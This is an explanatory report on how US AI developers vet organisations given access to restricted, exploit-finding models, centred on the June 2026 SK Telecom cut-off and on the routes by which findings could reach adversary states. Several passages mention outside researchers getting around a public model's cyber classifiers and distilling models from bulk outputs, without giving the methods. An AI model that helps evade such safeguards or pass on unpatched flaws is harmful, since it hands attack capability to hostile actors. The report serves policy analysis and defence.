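# Vetting foreign-linked recipients of advanced AI models

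## Restricted AI models and the organisations allowed to use them

Since early 2026, the leading American AI developers have limited some of their models to selected organisations because these models are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. A *recipient* is an organisation that has this access or has applied for it, such as the network equipment maker Cisco or a water utility whose application is pending. Vetting is the check a developer makes, often with the US government, before granting access and again if doubts arise later. Recipients with links to a country such as China raise a particular worry because that country could gain the model's abilities through them. In June 2026, the White House had the developer Anthropic cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, over alleged ties to China, which SK Telecom denies.

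### What a cyber-capable model does

All large software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, and the code or steps that take advantage of it are called an exploit. Until recently, few people had the skill to find serious vulnerabilities. A cyber-capable model finds them, and often writes the exploits too, with little human help.

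Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of software flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

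Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026, found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that this is more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with an earlier OpenAI model.

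Defenders and attackers can both use a model that finds security flaws, whether to patch them or to break in. Defenders also need exploits, so barring models from writing them would hinder legitimate work. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how much damage it could do, and penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, use exploits routinely. The wording of a request is a poor guide to its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from someone planning an attack. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the risk depends on the user as well as on the model, which is the basic case for vetting.

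### How recipients reach the model, and what they could pass on

An AI model is in practice a large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, for any purpose and for as long as they like. Recipients of restricted models normally don't get the weights, which stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The recipient sends requests and receives answers over the internet. The first organisations with Mythos Preview reached it through Anthropic's programming interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI provides access in much the same way. Its *Daybreak Red* documentation gives programmers a model name to put in their requests, and the name works only after OpenAI has separately approved the account.

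A developer that hosts its model can monitor how recipients use it and cut off their access. It would lose both controls if it handed over the model file. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required traffic to its strongest models to be stored for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Cutting off a recipient prevents future use but does nothing about what the recipient has already received.

*Diversion* is the passing of a model's abilities or findings from an approved recipient to someone who has no approval. An engineer at an approved bank who lets a friend's company run scans through the bank's account has diverted the model. Since the weights never leave the host, a recipient has only three things to divert:

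- Use: somebody else's requests go in under the recipient's name, as in the bank example.
- Outputs: the recipient hands on what the model wrote, such as exploit code. A large enough collection of answers can also help to train a rival model, a technique called distillation.
- Findings: the recipient hands on the knowledge that a certain program has a certain hole.

Findings are the easiest of these to overlook. A finding may fit in a paragraph of text, and it is very useful to an attacker until users install the patch, which can take a while. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first recipients had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by early June, and described checking, reporting and patching them as the new bottleneck. Recipients therefore probably hold details of many unpatched flaws in widely used software at any given time. When Anthropic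 announced its own unpatched findings in April, it published only cryptographic hashes, which let a company prove later what it knew without revealing the details. Hashes aren't enough for a recipient's engineers, who need the full details to do their work.

A developer can also limit what a customer could divert by withholding direct access to the model and providing only its results. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can access and steer the model directly, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk. Its Claude Security product follows this idea by having the restricted model scan code that the customer owns and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. OpenAI has a similar arrangement,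 the *Daybreak Defense Network*, in which security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products, or have their own staff operate the models and give clients the results. Far more organisations therefore benefit from these models than have direct access to them, and the vetting problem is most serious for those with direct access.

### Project Glasswing

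Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was meant to give defenders a head start in repairing the most important software. Anthropic expected other developers to match the capabilities of its Mythos Preview model before long, perhaps without the same caution. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch. Three run the largest cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), three make chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two sell security software (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Nearly all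 the launch organisations are large American technology companies, so their foreign links probably caused little concern.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 member organisations based in more than 15 countries. Some came from industries that the first group had hardly covered, including power, water, healthcare, hardware and communications. Anthropic chose the new members for the damage that an attack on their code would do, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the total was more than 200 companies and governments, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying to get in.

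A programme that chooses members for their importance will repeatedly encounter candidates with foreign ties. The companies whose failure would hurt the most people are very often big, international and old, with shareholders, suppliers and offices in many countries.

### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Three of Anthropic's model names are easy to mix up.

| Model | First offered | Who could use it at first |
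|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Glasswing members |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Glasswing members, as an upgrade from Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | The general public |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has added safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or signs of distillation, and pass those requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Anthropic has lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5. The two are effectively the same for ordinary programming, since more than 95% of Fable sessions in Anthropic's early data never triggered a classifier.

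The advantage Glasswing members had over the public in June was therefore access without a filter. This also means that vetting controls only one route to the restricted abilities, since someone who learned to trick the classifiers could get those abilities from the public model without being vetted. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no general method of doing this in more than 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such tricks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

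### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic and took a different view of who should decide who gets access. On 5 February 2026 it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which its models refuse fewer security requests from users who prove their identity. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's then current model trained to refuse less.

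Anthropic had picked its members, but OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria that it could increasingly automate, such as the identity checks that banks run on new customers. This approach is attractive for a small security firm that would never be listed as critical infrastructure. It is weaker at detecting foreign ties, because an identity check establishes who the applicant is but reveals much less about who owns the applicant or could pressure it.

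OpenAI announced Daybreak in May 2026 as a wider cybersecurity initiative, and now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme "Daybreak Access". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers the company set up in August. Daybreak Blue offers general models with the outer filters removed, for defensive work such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity, for approved users who look for new flaws and test exploits.

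OpenAI also compared the tiers by giving its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the public filters on and 2.0% in the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. The two models were more evenly matched on skill, with each scoring higher on two of OpenAI's four other tests. The main benefit of Red approval at the time was therefore access to a model that refused fewer requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, is also more skilled, and OpenAI says it outperforms the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks.

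### Access at the end of 2026

The single members' list has given way to a ladder. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic relaunched its *Cyber Verification Program* with three tiers, and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. All three include recent Mythos models, with safeguards that differ by tier:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
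- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers the testing of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

A freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply for a Mythos model, which would not have been possible in April. Knowing that someone has access to Mythos is therefore no longer very informative without knowing their access tier. The current versions are Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which still passes many cyber and biology requests to weaker models.

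OpenAI keeps its two Daybreak tiers. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of Red customers, and OpenAI said the rest would follow within weeks. By then, OpenAI had also placed its general model, GPT-6 Astra, at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Axios explained in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released Astra to the public but kept its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through the Fairwind Program.

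### Ties, and three questions about a recipient

An *adversary state* is a country that the vetting government treats as hostile. For the United States, these are chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the four that Anthropic named at the Glasswing launch as sources of state-sponsored attacks. A *tie* is any link of ownership, business, staff, location or legal duty between a recipient and such a state. For example, a European software company has a tie to China if it has a development office in Shanghai or has sold a tenth of its shares to a Chinese investor.

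A tie is a fact about a company, and people draw quite different fears from it. At least three questions tend to run together.

One concern in vetting is that a recipient is hostile, meaning that the people in charge want to help an adversary state or that the state itself is in charge. The clearest example would be a security consultancy that an intelligence service has set up as a front. No condition of access would make such a recipient safe, because it would look for ways around every condition.

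An adversary state could force even an honest company to help it. If the company has engineers in Shanghai, officials there can put pressure on them or on the local subsidiary, whatever the head office wants. The risk depends on where the company's people, assets and legal duties are. Keeping the Shanghai office from accessing the model might be enough to address it.

An organisation's vulnerability to theft by an adversary state does not necessarily depend on its foreign ties. A hospital supplier in Ohio with no foreign shareholder and careless passwords may be an easier target than a multinational with a large security department. Most of the controls Anthropic requires in its upper tiers, such as phishing-resistant logins and devices under the organisation's control, protect against theft. Its published checklist for applicants includes a legal name, an address and a registration number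 but nothing on shareholders or foreign offices, though the joint review with the US government may well cover them.

The three questions can overlap. If an employee copies a list of unpatched flaws because police in their home country have threatened a relative, the employee has been coerced and the employer has suffered a theft. But each question needs its own evidence and has its own remedy, and saying only that a company "has ties to China" doesn't make clear which one the speaker means.

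## The SK Telecom case of June 2026

US officials made this kind of loose claim about SK Telecom's ties when they had Anthropic end the carrier's access to Claude Mythos, and they have never said publicly what those ties are. Most public information about the case comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post, Axios and Wired. Their accounts conflict on whether the White House threatened Anthropic over the carrier, and on whether the carrier was one reason the government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models on 12 June.

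### SK Telecom joins Project Glasswing

South Korea's science ministry and several Korean companies began looking into Project Glasswing soon after its launch in April. *Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and KISA join Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Ko, 2026) reports that many people in the country thought membership essential because Mythos was better than any domestic model. SK Telecom, already an investor in Anthropic, had at first stepped back. Around the start of June, Herald Business reported that the carrier was trying again, apparently encouraged by South Korea's recent entry into OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

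On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos access to about 150 new organisations but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Some Korean recipients were identified within two days. On 3 June, the science ministry said that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body, had secured access alongside major Korean companies, according to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*.

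On 4 June, SK Telecom itself told DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, that it was testing the model "in accordance with strict regulations and management guidelines". Ko reported the same day that SK Telecom and KISA already had access. The chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix were still completing final steps, including a check that they met Anthropic's security requirements. SK Telecom had presumably already passed the same check.

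The model was Claude Mythos Preview, as 전 (2026) reported at the time in *SKT, 앤트로픽 ‘클로드 미토스’ 접근권 확보...앤트로픽 ‘글래스윙’ 참여*. Some later articles got this wrong. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, wrote that the early access was to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* also named Mythos 5. Anthropic released both models on 9 June, five days after SK Telecom's announcement. The mistake matters because the order of 12 June covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a reader who believes that SK Telecom joined to use Mythos 5 could easily conclude that officials aimed the order at the carrier.

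### The approved list and the late additions

The Washington Post published the fullest account of the government's side on 15 June. Its sources were two anonymous White House officials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. They said that Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations a few weeks earlier, and that the administration had approved it. Many of the 111 were overseas, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic then told officials about roughly 50 more organisations, which had "already received access" (the Post, quoted in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*).

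The officials also complained about a delay. Anthropic "did not identify the new recipients for days", according to a passage of the Post article that the blogger Reece (2026) reproduced, and senior officials began to consider using export controls to take the technology back. When Anthropic handed over the names, the officials saw that the list included a South Korean carrier they suspected of having ties to China.

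The list and the additions come to about 161 organisations, close to the 150 or so that Anthropic announced on 2 June. Together, the two groups are therefore probably the June expansion, in which case officials had approved about two-thirds of it in advance. Herald Business reported that SK Telecom renewed its bid only around the start of June. If so, that would help to explain why the carrier wasn't on the list that officials approved.

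Anthropic has described the process more favourably, saying in its 2 June announcement that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others. A source close to the company, cited in Axios' *They screwed us*, said it had always worked closely with the government on widening access to Mythos. Neither statement explains why about 50 names came separately or how long officials waited for them, so only the officials' account supports the claim of a delay.

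Reece thought the affair looked largely like a breakdown in communication, which is possible. A wait of a few days could mean that Anthropic wanted to avoid a second review, that staff thought the first approval was enough, or that they were slow to answer a request. The dates of the wait would help show which is right, but nobody has published them. SK Telecom's name was in the Korean press by 4 June, so if officials were still waiting then, they could have learned of this recipient without Anthropic's help.

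### The request to cut off SK Telecom

People on both sides agree that the White House asked Anthropic to end a carrier's access and that Anthropic quickly did so. A source close to Anthropic confirmed this to Herrera and Nolan but referred to the carrier only as a global telecommunications company. The Post didn't name the carrier either, but Wired identified it as SK Telecom. Wired found that the request came shortly after the June expansion and that Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

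The exact date of the request is uncertain. On the weekend after the order of 12 June, Axios placed the dispute "a couple of weeks ago". The source who spoke to Herrera and Nolan, whose article appeared on 18 June, said the request came "several weeks" earlier. Taken literally, these descriptions put the request before SK Telecom's announcement of 4 June or at about the same time. Wired's dating seems more likely, since a company would hardly announce access it had just lost. If Wired is right, SK Telecom lost the model within about a week of announcing its access.

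The White House and Anthropic disagree about whether the company acted under threat. The White House told Axios that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party" had Mythos. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company revoked the access without any such threat. According to Tom's Hardware, Wired also found that nobody had threatened export controls at that point.

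The officials who spoke to the Post made a weaker claim than the White House made to Axios. They said that senior officials had begun to *consider* export controls, which they could have done without telling Anthropic. Anthropic's account is therefore compatible with the Post's but not with the one in Axios. Neither side has published a letter or message that would settle the matter. The answer affects how much credit Anthropic should get for acting quickly, because cutting off a customer under threat shows less about a company's judgement than doing so on request.

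Descriptions of the carrier also vary, from a suspicion of "ties to China" to "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". The second is a much more serious accusation, since it suggests that the company might answer to the party. SK Telecom's own business in China is small, though its parent group has large interests there. Officials haven't made public any evidence for the more serious accusation.

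### From Amazon's report to the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the model's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan, who got this sequence from two people familiar with Amazon, add that Jassy expressed concern to Bessent about the cyber capabilities of other developers' models.

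On 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had tense calls with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei didn't persuade the officials, who thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a security problem, according to Politico's reporting as summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

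Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required a government licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals. By 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also said that the company had seen a demonstration of the bypass, which had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

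Each side blames the other for the escalation. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously and had claimed Amodei was out of reach at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. The source said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

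The order didn't mention Mythos Preview, the model that SK Telecom had joined Glasswing to use. At least some Glasswing members kept their access to it, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, but Anthropic told ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that the agency could no longer accept its invitation to join.

### Whether China prompted the order

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the order and included an official's explanation that focused on the bypass. A day later, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different explanation. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, answered questions about the order in Congress (S&P Global, 2026). The main accounts of the government's reasons follow.

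| Date | Speaker | Reason given for the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | An official who spoke to Axios | Another company reported a bypass, and Anthropic would not pause the release |
| 12 June | Anthropic | The company understood the reason to be a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards |
| 13 June | A person who spoke to Albergotti | Partly a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos |
| 13 June | David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, on X | A warning about the bypass, which Sacks said Amodei refused to fix |
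| 15 June | White House officials who spoke to the Washington Post | Lost trust over the added recipients, then Amazon's report |
| July | Kessler, in Congress | The government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model |

The bypass was almost certainly the immediate cause of the order, which came one day after Jassy's call with Bessent. Anthropic had already cut off SK Telecom by then. The order covered the model Amazon had tested and its unfiltered version, but not the model SK Telecom had joined to use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House didn't raise Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the export controls. That statement is consistent with an earlier, separate conversation about SK Telecom.

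The form of the order is weak evidence for the China explanation. A ban on foreigners is a natural response to fears about foreign access but an odd remedy for a bypass, which works just as well for American users. However, export controls are designed to restrict foreign access, and officials who wanted to act within hours may have used them because they were the legal tool available. The official who spoke to Axios also said the models were being kept locked down because the government's own national security systems first needed a few weeks of hardening.

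The carrier probably mattered because it made officials less willing to trust Anthropic when the bypass came up. Officials who spoke to the Post made this connection. Herrera and Nolan relay the Post's reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing the administration to impose emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo suggested that the directive might have been "already locked and loaded" by then, with Amazon's findings as the last straw. That seems too strong, since officials may consider a measure and never adopt it.

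Gizmodo also pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Washington Post, as the Post itself disclosed. His ownership is a reason to read the Post's account with some care, because focusing on the carrier makes Amazon's part in the order look smaller. But Albergotti had reported a suspicion about China two days earlier in a different outlet, Semafor, so the ownership isn't a reason to dismiss the account. Albergotti didn't know which organisation was under suspicion or how it had got access. The "China-linked group" was probably the unnamed Korean carrier in the Post's article, as Gizmodo assumed, but the phrase could also describe an outsider who had got in without approval.

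Kessler's testimony doesn't resolve the question. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Kessler described the risk as "dissemination", which could cover both a public model with a weak filter and a restricted model held by a questionable recipient.

### The carriers' denials

The Post's description fitted any of South Korea's three big carriers, and all of them had responded by 16 June. LG Uplus was perhaps the most obvious suspect, since it uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its wired and wireless networks, but it said it had never applied for access to Mythos. KT said an internal review had found no such issues. SK Telecom said nobody had confirmed the anonymous sources' claims and that "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", according to Asia Business Daily.

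If true, LG Uplus's statement rules that company out. SK Telecom disputed the alleged ties but didn't tell the press whether Anthropic had ended its access. SK Telecom was also the only one of the three to have announced that it was in Glasswing, so its name was fairly easy to guess even before Wired published it.

Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 17 June. At the press conference, it avoided specific comment on the reports about Korean carriers, according to Shin, a reporter for the Korean news site Edaily. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic also signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry, naming SK Telecom among its local partners. Anthropic would hardly have named SK Telecom if it believed the carrier was working for China, though it also had a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the company, which is an investor in Anthropic.

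The US government has never published its evidence for the alleged ties. The Post's account explains how officials came across the carrier's name but not why they suspected it. Their suspicion could have come from secret intelligence, public business records or a misunderstanding, and an outsider can't tell which. The officials alleged ties rather than misuse, and there is no public evidence that SK Telecom misused Mythos or passed on anything it learned from the model.

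It is also unclear whether SK Telecom has regained access. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), but foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer than the public. A set of American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, after the government approved this on 26 June. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reports that at the start of July Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners. Neither Anthropic nor SK Telecom appears to have said publicly whether SK Telecom was among those that later regained access.

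## How a model's abilities could reach an adversary state through a recipient

US officials told reporters that SK Telecom had ties to China, but did not say what they feared those ties would lead to. A model's abilities could reach an adversary state through a recipient in at least five ways. The recipient, or one of its employees, could run the model on the state's behalf. The recipient could hand over the flaws that the model finds, or let affiliates and contractors use its access. Hackers could break into the recipient's systems and take what is stored there. Someone could also collect the model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them. Some of these routes have documented cases, while others are supported by little more than suspicion.

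### The recipient or an insider works for the adversary

After an organisation passes vetting and receives an account, some of its users could do work for the adversary state. Management might direct that work because an intelligence service controls or has pressured it, or one employee might do it secretly. The developer may have trouble noticing either. For example, an engineer at a phone company has good reason to scan the open-source software in the company's network for vulnerabilities. If a foreign defence ministry uses the same software, the results are just as useful for attacking the ministry, and the developer sees the same request whichever purpose the engineer has.

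There is no confirmed public case of a restricted model's abilities reaching an adversary state through a recipient. The closest is a suspected case involving a China-linked group, which Albergotti reported in June.

Older evidence shows that companies in a trusted defensive programme can have ties to offensive hacking. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security firms early warning of flaws, and The Wire China's *Microsoft’s Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that one Chinese member was a subsidiary of Qi An Xin, a leading Chinese security company. Qi An Xin also owned 13% of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose internal files leaked in 2024. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, adds that many Chinese security firms have "cyber militia" units whose employees serve directly under the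 military.

These links are suggestive, but a shareholding doesn't prove that Qi An Xin gave i-Soon anything. Security companies everywhere hire former hackers. Mei Danowski, a researcher who follows the Chinese industry, told The Wire China that two members that had hired them, NSFOCUS and VenusTech, were old companies with large global businesses. Danowski thought it reasonable for Microsoft to choose them if they weren't on a sanctions list.

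Vetting can do quite a lot to guard against a hostile organisation, because owners, managers and major clients usually leave records, but much less to guard against a lone insider, who would not show up in the company's records. Limiting the number of logins helps a little. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, said that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos at the first 40 or so companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic's later limit of 75 users per organisation for Red Team Access leaves far fewer people for an intelligence service to recruit.

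### The recipient passes on the flaws it finds

A recipient can also use the model for legitimate work and then share the findings with an adversary state, either willingly or because a law requires it. China has had such a law since 2021, and it is probably the clearest reason to ask where a recipient does business.

Three Chinese government bodies issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September of that year. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary for clients of the law firm Han Kun, set out different duties for different groups:

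- Makers of hardware and software must report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.
- Network operators must promptly check and repair flaws in their systems. Duan and Xie list no duty to report these flaws to the ministry.
- People and organisations that look for flaws, such as security researchers, may not publish them before the maker has a fix, except through a joint process with the maker and the authorities. They also may not give undisclosed flaws to anyone abroad other than the maker.
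- Everyone else may report flaws to the ministry, and the government encourages them to.

A maker that refuses to comply, or whose failure to do so has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). This is small for a multinational, though a company with a large Chinese business may worry more about its relations with regulators.

Others read the two-day duty more broadly. In *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) wrote that companies doing business in China must report flaws in products they use as well as in those they make. They cited Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators punished for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software that Alibaba didn't write. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says the two-day deadline also covers network operators. The law firm Garrigues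 notes that this category includes any company that owns or manages a network, which means most companies.

The disagreement matters for vetting. Suppose the Shanghai branch of a foreign bank uses a restricted model and finds a security flaw in Linux. On Duan and Xie's reading, the branch may keep quiet until Linux's developers have fixed the flaw, while on the wider reading it has two days to tell the ministry. A careful model developer would plan for the wider reading, since a branch that fears its regulator might well follow it.

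Even the narrow reading could apply to companies with no Chinese owner. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on a list of companies that report flaws in their own industrial control products to the ministry's database. An American or Korean equipment maker that sells in China could therefore have to report a flaw to the ministry after a restricted model found it in one of the company's products. Many of the companies that developers most want to help are equipment makers like these.

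### Where the reports go

The ministry must share what it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to cyber incidents. CNCERT/CC runs a database that partner organisations can read. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, and a military contractor that earlier reporting had linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

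The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database, to which companies report flaws voluntarily. In 2023 it had 151 member companies. From the membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that these companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. Neither figure is a count of observed flaws. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes what members receive in return, including money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts.

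It is harder to show that Chinese hackers then use the reported flaws. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that the intelligence service had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and that the new rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution, however, that less than a year of data isn't a trend. Leaked i-Soon chats mention a request to the police ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the chats, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

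All of this evidence is circumstantial, and Cary and Del Rosso think the database probably also helps Chinese security firms detect attacks. But several independent sources agree, so it seems more likely than not that some reported flaws reach state hackers.

A reported flaw is more useful to the ministry the longer the maker takes to repair it. The security company Mandiant measured an average of about nine days between report and patch in 2018–2019. At that speed, if the ministry received a report on the second day, it would have about a week before the patch. It would probably have longer for flaws that AI models find, because these models find flaws faster than people can patch them.

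### Microsoft's experience with early warnings

The closest precedent for a restricted-access programme is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008. Microsoft warns about 100 vetted security firms of flaws in its products before it releases the patches, so that the firms can prepare protections for their customers. Most members get 24 hours' notice and a smaller group gets up to two weeks. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese members in 2025, including 12 that were also official supporters of the Chinese intelligence service's vulnerability database and had agreed to supply it with flaws.

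Microsoft has suspected leaks at least three times. In 2012 it expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies for disclosing information about a major Windows flaw. In 2021 it investigated two Chinese members, whose names have never become public, after state-linked hackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through its Exchange email software.

The third case, in July 2025, involved flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft first saw attacks on 7 July, a day before the planned patch. At least three Chinese groups took part, and the victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Several experts concluded from the timing that a member had probably leaked the details. Beijing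 denied any involvement in the hacking.

Microsoft then stopped giving advance notice to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported. It also stopped sending them sample code that demonstrates a flaw. According to Windows Central, they now get a more general written description at the same time as the patch.

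FDD thought this decision appeared to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP information to its hackers, which goes further than the evidence. Microsoft hasn't said what its investigation found, and it might have tightened its rules because a leak was possible, without having proved one. A researcher had also demonstrated a SharePoint weakness at a contest in Berlin in May, which gave attackers another reason to look for flaws in SharePoint. The timing makes a leak plausible, but Microsoft has named a culprit only once, in the 2012 expulsion.

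The new terms are still a useful example. Microsoft based the limit on a legal duty that all the Chinese members share, so it didn't have to decide which of them were dishonest. It also kept them in the program; expelling them would have left their customers in China less protected. But an AI developer can't copy the arrangement exactly, because Microsoft controls what it tells MAPP members, whereas a recipient with direct access to a model can find flaws itself in any software it chooses to scan. The nearest equivalent would be to give such a recipient only a product like Claude Security, which scans code that the customer owns. Even then, a recipient that makes its own products would still have a duty to report flaws in them.

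### Access spreads to contractors and affiliates

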